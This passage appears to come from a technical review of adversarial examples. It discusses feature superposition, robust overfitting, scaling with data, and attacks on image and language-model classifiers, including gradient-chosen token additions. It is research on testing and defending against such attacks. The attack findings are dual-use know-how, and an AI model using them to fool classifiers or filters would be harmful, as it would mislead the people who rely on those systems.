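All of this evidence comes from fairly small networks. Neither Ilyas and colleagues nor Crawford and colleagues used a network larger than a ResNet50, which has about 25 million parameters, and Mouton and colleagues used a smaller network on 32-by-32-pixel images. They expect the same pattern in vision transformers and at higher resolutions but have not tested either.

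## Interference between features that share neurons

Bugs can also come from the way a network represents features internally. Here, a feature is any property of the input that a layer represents, such as fur or a wheel, whether or not it predicts the label. A layer with 512 neurons can keep 512 features completely separate by giving each one its own direction in the space of activations, at right angles to all the others. It can represent more than 512 only if some of the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. A feature that is present then produces false signals for the features it overlaps with, and researchers call this interference.

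### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features. The arrangement with the least overlap spaces three directions of length 1 evenly around a circle:

$$v_1=(1,\,0),\quad v_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\quad v_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

To get the layer's activations, multiply each direction by the strength of its feature and add the results. The next layer reads a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so if the true strengths are x₁, x₂ and x₃, the reading for feature 1 is

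$$x_1-0.5\,x_2-0.5\,x_3$$

If only feature 2 is present, with strength 1, the readouts for features 1 and 3 are both −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. The network therefore makes no mistakes on inputs with a single feature. If two features are present at full strength, the readout for each is only 0.5, but two features rarely occur together when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

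An attacker can use combinations of features that don't occur in natural inputs. If the attacker starts from an input with no features, raises x₁ by 0.1, and lowers x₂ and x₃ by 0.1 each, the reading for feature 1 is 0.2, twice what it would be without overlap.

The effect grows with the number of features. If 10,000 features point in random directions in 400 dimensions, two directions typically overlap by about 0.05. A natural input containing ten features at strength 1 then shifts the reading of any other feature by about 0.16, and subtracting 0.5 from every reading hides nearly all of this interference. But an attacker who changes every feature by 0.01, always in the direction that helps, can shift an absent feature's reading by about 4. This is the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, with overlaps in place of weights.

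In these calculations, the attacker changes the features directly, but a real attacker changes pixels. Once a perturbation reaches the layer, overlap gives the attacker no extra advantage, because moving the activations a distance of 1 along v₁ raises feature 1's reading by 1 no matter how many other features share the space. Superposition therefore makes a network easier to fool only if small pixel changes can move many features at once.

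### Toy models with known features

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) linked this interference to adversarial examples. In small models, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The researchers were hesitant to speculate about how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, took the idea further. Their toy model receives the strengths of 100 features, compresses them into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct all 100:

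$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying sparsity, which is how rarely features are present. When every feature is always present, representing extra features causes constant interference, so the model leaves most of them out. When features are rare, they seldom interfere with each other, and the model can represent many more. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models, in which each feature was present in 10% to 100% of the inputs. They measured superposition by dividing the sum of the squared weights by the number of hidden units. This roughly counts the features per dimension, because each represented feature has a direction of length about 1.

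They then attacked each model with perturbations whose L2 norm was 10% of the average input's. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. With the attack from the 2022 paper, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. With a more standard gradient attack, vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

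Changing the sparsity also changes the data, which could affect vulnerability in other ways. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the models with rarer features look more robust, not less. Their reverse experiment avoids the problem by comparing models trained on equally sparse data. Adversarial training lowered both the vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the pair of models they examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one. The adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition.

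Interference clearly affects how vulnerable this toy model is to adversarial attacks. But the model reconstructs its input and has no classes, so "vulnerable" here means that an attack increases the reconstruction error.

### Measuring superposition in ResNet18

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, and Gorton and Lewis had no way to change how much superposition it has. They could only test whether adversarial training reduces superposition, using ResNet18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5.

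Their proxy was the reconstruction loss of a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that tries to rebuild a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a long list it has learned. In their main test, it could use 8, 16 or 32 directions per input. If a layer packs in more features, more of them should be active at once, and a fixed number of directions should rebuild the activations less accurately. The activations of the more robust networks were consistently easier to rebuild.

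Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of another reason for this, but lower-rank weights could be one. *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adversarial training makes weights sparser and lower in rank, which means that a layer's output varies in fewer directions. This would make the layer's activations easier to rebuild even if the features overlapped just as much within those directions.

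They also found that PGD examples activated more of the autoencoder's features than natural images did (351 versus 126 in the last stage of the network). This would be expected if the attack worked through many overlapping features, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations might also need more features to describe any unusual activation.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a more mixed result with a different measure. They calculated how an autoencoder's total activation is divided among its features and converted this into an effective number of features:

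$$F=e^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Here p_i is feature i's share of the total. F is 100 if 100 features have equal shares, and much smaller if a few of them dominate. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition everywhere. But when Bereska and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, the effective number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep layers. Across their experiments, the number tended to rise when the task was easy and the network wide, and to fall when the task was hard or the network narrow. The two papers may therefore agree about ImageNet, a much harder task than CIFAR-10. Still, networks can apparently become more robust while superposition increases in some of their layers.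 This measure depends on autoencoders too, and Bereska and colleagues warn that training the autoencoder differently can change the count for the same network.

### Why attacks on overlapping features can transfer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a toy classification problem. Each class has its own input numbers, and the true class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum, so it can be recalculated after any attack. A linear network compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes and then computes a score for each class.

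Suppose each class has one input number and the network uses the same direction v_i to store and to read class i. To change the answer from class 1 to class 2 with an L2 perturbation of a given length, it is best to change each input number in proportion to

$$\delta_i\propto v_i\cdot(v_2-v_1)$$

An attacker should therefore also change the inputs of unrelated classes if their directions overlap with v₂ − v₁. PGD found nearly this perturbation, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is expected because PGD follows the gradient, and the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the formula alone doesn't establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

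Removing the superposition provides better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples. With two dimensions and an L2 budget of 0.2, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight, although extra classes also make the task harder. With five dimensions, accuracy fell less, from 92.0% with five classes to 33.5% with twenty.

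Whether an attack transfers depends on how each network arranges its features. Suppose two networks both have v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). In network A, v₃ is halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), while in network B it is (0.71, −0.71). The best attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the third input in A but lowers it strongly in B. The attack δ = (−1, 1, −1.41) changes the difference between the two scores by 4 in B but by only 2 in A, where the third input doesn't affect the difference.

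Correlations in the data can force different networks into the same arrangement. Features that often occur together would interfere often, so training tends to place them where they interfere least. If the inputs are independent, many arrangements work equally well and each training run ends up with a different one. Stevinson and colleagues compared three kinds of data, using seven classes in two dimensions:

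| Correlations in the input | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Each class tends to occur with one partner | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes in a ring tend to occur together | 98% |

In the last case, the data fix the order of the classes around the circle, so two networks differ by little more than a rotation. Rotating all the directions together doesn't change their overlaps, and the best attack depends only on those overlaps. Attacks can therefore transfer because the networks respond in the same way to correlations in the data, even if they have not memorised any of the same accidental patterns.

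### Overlap in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10. They inserted a narrow layer just before the ten class scores. The fewer dimensions this layer has, the more the ten class directions have to overlap. They attacked the models with an L∞ budget of 2/255. For each attack, they measured how the scores changed for the eight classes other than the source and target, and compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps.

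| Dimensions | Average overlap | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations show that overlap affects what an attack does to the other classes, but not that overlap is why the attack succeeds. Any attack that moves the activations from "truck" towards "car" will also change the scores of classes whose directions overlap with that movement.

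The last column tests the interference account more directly and does not support it. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap by a factor of five, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. The attack fooled the network on roughly 80% of the images it originally classified correctly with two dimensions, and 85% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues take the small change in the last column as evidence that vulnerability is not simply a lack of capacity. It also suggests that overlap between the class directions was not the main reason these networks were easy to fool. Interference in earlier layers could still be the main reason, since the experiment didn't change those layers.

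Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. In their toy problem, interference produces adversarial examples, and removing the interference eliminates them. But a network can have other weaknesses, and an attack exploits whichever one needs the smallest perturbation. For example, a tilted linear boundary is vulnerable even when there are enough dimensions for every feature.

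Their explanation of transfer is also limited, because the networks they trained did not always share an arrangement. When they started from a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, but the order of the class directions differed in each run. If shared arrangements in this layer explain transfer, attacks should transfer less well between such networks.

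### The link to non-robust features

Adversarial training reduces superposition in Gorton and Lewis's toy model. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that this happens because the model drops non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space.

To test this, he strengthened 30 of the 100 features by multiplying their values by 6 and weakened the other 70 by multiplying theirs by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels he tried, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weakened features. The ordinary model dropped none at the two highest levels.

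The match is exact, but the set-up makes it easy to get. When each feature is present in 10% of the inputs, a faint feature has a strength of about 0.19 when present, while the attacker's L2 budget is about 0.9. The attacker can therefore create or erase faint features at will, and the model can ignore them with little increase in reconstruction error. The experiment also has no labels, so it can't test whether the dropped features were useful in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi acknowledges that his version of their distinction is only an approximation.

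The result shows how the two accounts could fit together. Faint features that help on natural data add to the crowding in a layer, and adversarial training might remove those features and reduce the crowding at the same time. In that case, lower superposition in a robust network could be a side effect of dropping non-robust features rather than the reason for its robustness.

### A bug without overfitting

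Interference mostly fits the definition of a bug. If the direction for "wheel" happens to overlap with the direction for "dog's ear", a faint wheel pattern makes the network slightly more likely to detect an ear, even though wheels don't predict ears in the data.

But interference comes from limited capacity rather than overfitting. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that it may persist even with unlimited data, because a model with too few dimensions can lower its average error by representing more features with some overlap. In this respect, interference resembles the bias of gradient descent.

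Weight decay, a common remedy for overfitting that penalises large weights, might even make interference worse. When Stevinson and colleagues increased it in vision transformers trained without the narrow layer, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the attacks and the overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They didn't report whether the networks also became easier to fool.

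Fixing this bug can reduce accuracy, as dropping the faint coordinate does in World 2. If a layer can't get wider, removing the overlap means giving up features, some of which may be needed for accuracy. A wider layer avoids this trade-off only if training doesn't fill the extra dimensions with more features.

Adversarial examples caused by interference could also pass the tests for useful features. They can transfer between networks with separate training sets, as long as correlations in the data lead the networks to arrange their features in the same way. They might even pass the relabelling experiment. In the example with three features, the most efficient L2 attack on feature 1 changes the three strengths in the ratio 1 : −0.5 : −0.5, so two-thirds of its squared length is a real increase in feature 1. With 10,000 features in 400 dimensions, the real increase would be only about 4%, but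 a new network might still learn from it. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling result similarly, suggesting that the perturbations combine useful features that interfere with one another. Running the relabelling experiment on Stevinson and colleagues' toy problem, where every overlap is known, would be a good test of this.

### What is untested in large models

Experiments still need to test whether reducing superposition in a real network, without adversarial training, makes it harder to attack. Widening the layer before the class scores reduces superposition only in that layer, and it barely improved robustness. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that could be used for such a test. It makes a language model's features nearly at right angles to each other while the model still performs well on a given task. The paper leaves open whether this makes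 the model harder to attack.

It's also unclear how interference changes with model size. Larger models have more dimensions, but they also seem to represent more features, so the number of features per dimension could rise or fall. Stevinson and colleagues conjecture that their mechanism still matters in the largest models, but they haven't tested it there. In work they describe as preliminary, they used sparse autoencoders to compare how CLIP, a model that matches images to text, represents natural and attacked images. They looked at which features the attacks activated, but didn't measure whether overlap between those features caused the mistakes.

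## What reducing overfitting does for large image models

Vulnerability caused by overfitting should disappear with enough data, though interference between features may persist. If overfitting were the main reason image classifiers are easy to fool, more data, regularisation and early stopping should make them robust without adversarial training. Much of this prediction can now be checked, because researchers have trained ordinary models on hundreds of millions of images.

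### Ordinary training with far more data

The cleanest way to prevent overfitting is to never show the network the same example twice, which gives it little chance to memorise random details of its training set. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) tested the effect of this using CIFAR-5m, a set of more than five million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. One copy of each network trained on 50,000 images for 100 epochs, while the other saw 5 million different images once each. The two copies had very similar errors on test images, so repeating images did little harm to natural error. The comparison did not cover adversarial error.

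Gilmer and colleagues did attack networks trained this way on the concentric spheres, and the ReLU network was still vulnerable in 500 dimensions. (With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.)

For photographs, the evidence comes from models trained on very large datasets. The baseline is an ordinary WideResNet, a wider version of the ResNet, tested on CIFAR-10. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that it classifies 94.78% of unmodified test images correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0% under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

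OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images, 8,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested a large version of CLIP on ImageNet. It scored 76.6% on unmodified images and 0% under attack with an L∞ budget of 4/255, and it also scored 0% under attack on five other sets of test images. *Robust CLIP* (2024) reports that two of the attacks in AutoAttack completely broke an ordinary CLIP model at both budgets tested.

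*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) found that gradient attacks are also extremely effective against vision transformers, with L∞ budgets of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 on ImageNet. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) used AutoAttack to test whether pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, makes ordinary models more robust. Pretraining made the standard vision transformer more robust but made Swin, a related architecture, less robust. Both were less robust than adversarially trained models.

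None of these is a strict fresh-sample test, because training can go through even a huge dataset several times, and captions from the web are often wrong. Accuracy can also stay at 0% when robustness improves. If one network fails at a budget of 1/255 and another only at 3/255, both score 0% at 4/255. The results show that more data does not make ordinary training robust at these budgets, but it may move the decision boundary a little further from the images.

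Other kinds of attack do show a gradual improvement. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks succeeded less often on models with larger training sets, following roughly

$$\text{success rate (\%)}=55.53-3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images})$$

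Over the whole range of dataset sizes, this predicts a fall from about 36% to 23%. Part of the fall may come from model size, since the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. These attacks didn't limit the size of the perturbation or use the model's gradients. They included blur, artistic renditions and geometric patterns laid over the image, so they test robustness to unusual images more than robustness to small worst-case perturbations.

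### Inputs that photographs never constrain

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why ordinary networks stay so vulnerable. They started from an image of random noise and followed the gradient until the network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. After repeating this many times, they calculated how many dimensions the resulting images occupied:

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

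The λ's are the variances of the images along their principal directions. If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, d equals k. For the ordinary WideResNet, d was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. For CLIP's images, d was more than 135,000 out of 150,528, and it was about the same for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

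Salvatore and colleagues argue that the set of images a network labels "cat" fills so much of image space that every image is close to it. Across 18 networks, those whose sets had fewer dimensions were more robust, but even the most robust networks' sets had far more dimensions than the set of natural photographs.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the dimension count partly measures the same vulnerability it is supposed to explain. Random noise occupies nearly every dimension, so the count will stay high if small changes can turn noise into an image that the model confidently classifies as a cat. In the simplified model, raising the dimension reduces the typical L2 distance to a region from about 22 to about 7, which is still above the maximum L2 change of 1.7 that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

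Still, the noise images suggest one reason more photographs don't help. No photograph looks like random noise, so extra photographs never directly correct the network's answers on noise. As with the pixel that is black in every training image, the bug here is not overfitting.

### What a small gap can hide

A small gap between training and test accuracy doesn't rule out harm from wrong labels, even though it suggests little overfitting. Suppose 0.54% of the labels in both CIFAR-10's training set and its test set are wrong, and a network memorises all 270 wrong training labels but classifies every other image correctly. Its training accuracy is 100%, and its test accuracy is 99.46% because some test labels are wrong, so the gap is only about half a percentage point.

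Those 270 labels could still do a lot of damage. Even one memorised label did in the linear classifier for black and white squares. A small gap limits how many wrong labels a network can have memorised, but not how much harm each one does.

A better test would train two copies of a network for the same number of steps, one on repeated images and one on fresh images, and then attack both. Any difference in adversarial error would measure the overall effect of overfitting. It would not isolate the effect of the wrong labels, and the closest evidence on that is still the experiment with human labels on CIFAR-10. The test should also use several perturbation budgets, because both copies might have 0% accuracy at the usual one.

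### Adversarial training does overfit

In ordinary training, test accuracy usually holds up or improves even after a network fits its training set, so people tend to train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this is a mistake in adversarial training because of an effect they called robust overfitting. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, after 100 and 150 epochs. Adversarial error on test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though adversarial error on the training images kept falling.

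It happened on every dataset they tried. The table shows adversarial error on test images under PGD.

| Dataset | L∞ budget | Lowest during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Rice and colleagues continued training an ImageNet network that other researchers had released. Its final error fluctuated a lot, so the size of that increase is uncertain.

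Stopping training at the right moment recovers all the robustness lost to overfitting, but using the test set to choose that moment would be unfair. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 training images and stopped when adversarial error on those was lowest. A ResNet18 trained this way had an adversarial error of 46.9% on the test set, close to the best checkpoint's 46.7%. Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in the field. TRADES, the variant that balances accuracy against stability, had seemed clearly better than plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues stopped both early and tested them with the same PGD attack, plain adversarial training had an error of 43.2% and TRADES 45.0%.

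Other remedies for overfitting helped less than early stopping. The ResNet18's adversarial error at the end of training was 55.2% with the best amount of weight decay, 48.8% with a random square of each training image covered, and 49.1% with pairs of images and their labels blended. Wider networks were more robust, both at their best and at the end of training, but they still overfitted.

Overfitting therefore does real damage in adversarial training. But even at its best checkpoint, the CIFAR-10 network failed on 43.2% of test images, and most of that error must come from something other than training for too long.

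### Attacked images with labels that no longer fit

Adversarial training overfits badly on CIFAR-10, which is surprising because few of the dataset's labels are wrong. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that adversarial training creates its own label noise, because it perturbs each training image to look less like its class to the network but keeps the original label. Suppose an attack makes a group of cat pictures so ambiguous that "cat" is the right label for only 90% of them and "dog" for the rest. Adversarial training labels them all "cat", so 10% of the labels are effectively wrong.

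Dong and colleagues proved a lower bound on this noise. Leaving out a term in ε² and the sampling error, it is

$$\text{label noise}\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}$$

Here q is the average probability that an unmodified image's label is correct, given only the image. L describes how steeply the true class probabilities change near an image, and σ_m describes how strongly they curve. The bound predicts more noise for larger perturbation budgets and for more ambiguous images. In the paper's experiments, robust overfitting worsened with larger budgets, and training only on clear images reduced it.

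They also tested the effect of the attacked images separately from the rest of adversarial training. They used an adversarially trained network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a new network on those images without any further attacks. With a large perturbation limit, such as 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted. It didn't overfit when they added random noise instead, even noise of size 80/255. So changes to the images cause overfitting only if they push the images towards other classes.

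Their remedy is to relabel the attacked images. They train one network adversarially, then train a second using labels that mix the original label with the first network's class probabilities. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Labels for attacked images | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.35% | 41.42% |
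| Mixed with the first network's probabilities | 49.05% | 48.80% |

Relabelling almost eliminated robust overfitting, reducing the gap from 5.93 points to 0.25. But the best accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, and the attack still succeeded on about half the images.

The factor 1 − q is a weakness in the theory. If every unmodified image clearly belonged to one class, q would be 1 and the bound would not guarantee any noise. Relabelling may also help because the first network's probabilities contain information about how classes resemble each other, as in distillation. However, when Dong and colleagues trained a wide network for more than 1,000 epochs, its adversarial error eventually started falling again. This also happens in ordinary training with many wrong labels, so the result fits their explanation.

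### How far more data has raised robust accuracy

Extra data helps adversarial training much more than it helps ordinary training. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues reached 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues later added 500,000 photographs with labels guessed by an ordinary classifier, which lowered a ResNet18's best adversarial error from 46.7% to 40.2%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores networks with AutoAttack, lists a 2019 model trained with extra unlabelled data at 59.53% accuracy for an L∞ budget of 8/255.

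Researchers then turned to image generators, which can produce as many images as a training run can use. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. With rare exceptions, they used each image only once per network, so this is close to testing adversarial training on fresh samples. However, the generators imitate CIFAR-10, so their images may reproduce some of its chance patterns.

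Their best network reached 93.68% accuracy on unmodified images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, where the previous record was 71.07%. One in eight of its 500 million training samples came from CIFAR-10 itself, so it would have trained on each real image about 1,250 times. But another network trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7% under attack, so repeating the real images can't have mattered much.

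Adversarial training on ImageNet has improved too. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a then-record accuracy of 38.61% under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Wang and colleagues trained a CLIP model adversarially from the start on about a billion web images and reached 60.0% at the same budget. An ordinary CLIP model that other researchers had adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet reached 42.5%. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, Wang and colleagues' model scored 21.6% and the fine-tuned model scored 3.0%. The Wang model was also larger and learned from additional synthetic captions, so the extra images probably don't account for the whole difference.

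### The fitted limit

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to their results to predict how much further scaling could go. With perfect synthetic images, it is

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the dataset grows, but E remains however large both become. Worse synthetic images raise E. In one version of the fit, E is 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 for images from one of the better generators.

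The formula also gives the share of the removable loss due to limited data. For a fixed amount of computation, the best choice of N and D makes αA/N^α equal to βB/D^β, since otherwise shifting some computation from one to the other would lower the loss. The fitted exponents are nearly equal, so A/N^α and B/D^β must be nearly equal too. About 52% of the removable loss comes from limited data and 48% from limited model size. These shares apply only roughly to adversarial error, because the loss also includes performance on unmodified images.

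The limit corresponds to an accuracy of about 90% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Getting close to it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time. The best network had taken a little over 10²¹ operations to train. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and a better architecture or training method would change the curve.

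To find out what the remaining 10% might be, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified these images. The people were on average about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. If they had classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

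In 727 of the 2,629 images, the original class was no longer reliably recognisable. Some showed no clear object, while in others the attack had made a convincing picture of a different class. These 727 images aren't adversarial examples by the definition used here, because their true class has changed. They support Dong and colleagues' argument that attacks can invalidate labels. Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that this also happens to training images.

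The close match between the fitted limit and the human score may be partly a coincidence. The human score comes from only three researchers, and the attack was designed to fool the network rather than people. An attack on a more robust network might also produce more images that people find ambiguous, which would lower the human score.

### What more data removes and what it leaves

The table collects results for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

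| Network and training | Natural error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, ordinary | 5.2% | 100% |
| ResNet18, adversarial, end of training | 15.1% | 58.6% |
| ResNet18, adversarial, best checkpoint | 17.3% | 52.7% |
| Large WideResNet, adversarial, with synthetic images | 6.3% | 26.3% |

The networks differ in size, so the differences between rows don't measure the effect of training alone. Still, changing the training objective seems to matter most. Adversarial training lowers adversarial error by about 41 points without any new images. Choosing the best checkpoint removes another 6 points, the part due to robust overfitting. Hundreds of millions of synthetic images and a much larger network together remove about 26 more.

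About 7.3 points of the remaining 26.3% come from images whose class people can no longer reliably recognise, and the other 19.0 points are genuine adversarial examples. If the fitted formula is right, enough data and a large enough network would eliminate most of these examples, so a shortage of data limits adversarial training.

CLIP had 400 million training images and still scored 0% under attack, probably because nothing in its training rewarded robustness. A lack of data may therefore not be why ordinary networks are vulnerable. Bartoldson and colleagues used adversarial training for all the networks in their CIFAR-10 scaling study, so their results can't show how much the extra synthetic images would have helped without it. Ordinary training on the same images, with attacks at several budgets, would settle the question for CIFAR-10.

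## Bugs and features in large language and vision-language models

A language model is usually trained on most of its text only once or a few times, so it has less opportunity to overfit than a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for a hundred passes. Attackers can still fool language models. To judge why, we first need a definition of an adversarial example that works for text.

### What counts as a small change to a text

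A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can shift a pixel value by 1/255 but can't shift a token such as "good" slightly toward another such as "bad". *Evasion Attacks* (2026) adds that changes to a text have to preserve its meaning, and that text models are very sensitive to how a text splits into tokens.

Researchers therefore replace the norm budget with other conditions. *Breaking BERT* (2025) requires that people still give the text the same label, that its meaning stay similar, and that it still read fluently. Typical changes include synonyms, typos, and translation into another language and back, according to *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025). TextFooler, an attack that swaps in synonyms, pushed the accuracy of almost every model it targeted below 10% while changing less than 20% of the words. A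 reader who compared the two versions would notice the difference, so "imperceptible" here means only that the change wouldn't alter the reader's judgement.

Other attacks add conspicuous nonsense to the text and limit only the number of tokens or edits. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) allowed up to 512 edit steps and warn that models can look more robust than they are when the attacker gets fewer. So for text, the true class must still stay the same, but a limit on edits replaces ε.

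Only some of the evidence from images applies to text. The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues requires an attacker to shift thousands of coordinates slightly, whereas an attacker who adds ten tokens makes ten large changes. The simplest argument about wrong labels also largely fails, because it relies on turning an input into a nearby mislabelled training example, and adding ten tokens to an email almost never turns it into another email in the training data. A memorised wrong label can then do harm only if it changes how the model responds to many other texts. The distinction between bugs and useful features still applies, since it depends only on whether a pattern predicts the label in natural data.

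### Where a language model can still overfit

A language model is pre-trained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. If it sees a passage only once, it makes its predictions before that passage has influenced its weights, so its training loss is close to its loss on new text. This leaves little room for overfitting in the classical sense.

Repeated passages are an exception. A software licence or a famous poem may appear thousands of times on the web, so a model can memorise it word for word even in a single pass over the training data. Memorisation could also lead a model to give the usual answer to a famous riddle after someone has changed a word that changes the solution. This mistake isn't an adversarial example as defined here, because the correct answer has changed.

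Fine-tuning, which adapts a pre-trained model to a particular task, leaves much more room for overfitting because the training sets are often small. For example, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, fine-tuned classifiers for three epochs on 20,000 examples per task. Their largest Pythia model has 11.6 billion parameters, or 580,000 per example, so it has the capacity to memorise wrong labels. In two of the tasks, the labels record which of two answers people preferred. People often disagree about this, so memorised label noise is most likely to matter in those two tasks.

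### Model size and robustness

Howe and colleagues tested whether larger models are harder to fool. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, pre-trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens. The tasks included recognising spam, judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding which of two words is longer. Their strongest attack used the model's gradients to choose ten tokens to add to each text. They measured its success rate, the share of correctly classified texts that the model got wrong after the attack.

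Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on only some tasks. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help on film reviews and on judging which answer is less harmful, but not on spam.

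Accuracy on unmodified emails did not reveal how vulnerable the Pythia spam classifiers were to attack. The smallest and largest models both classified at least 98% of these emails correctly, yet an attack on the classifiers succeeded half the time using about a millionth of the computation used for pre-training.

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially, in rounds of 1,000 texts that mixed attacked and unmodified examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation. For any given model, doubling both the attacker's and the defender's computation still favoured the attacker. That advantage shrank as models grew, so the defender might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

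Accuracy on unmodified texts usually stayed the same or improved during this training. Tamber and colleagues also found that adversarial training can improve both robustness and ordinary performance in models that rank search results and in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. These results look more like World 1, where a classifier loses nothing by ignoring the direction the attack exploits. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy by several percentage points, as we would expect if it removes useful features.

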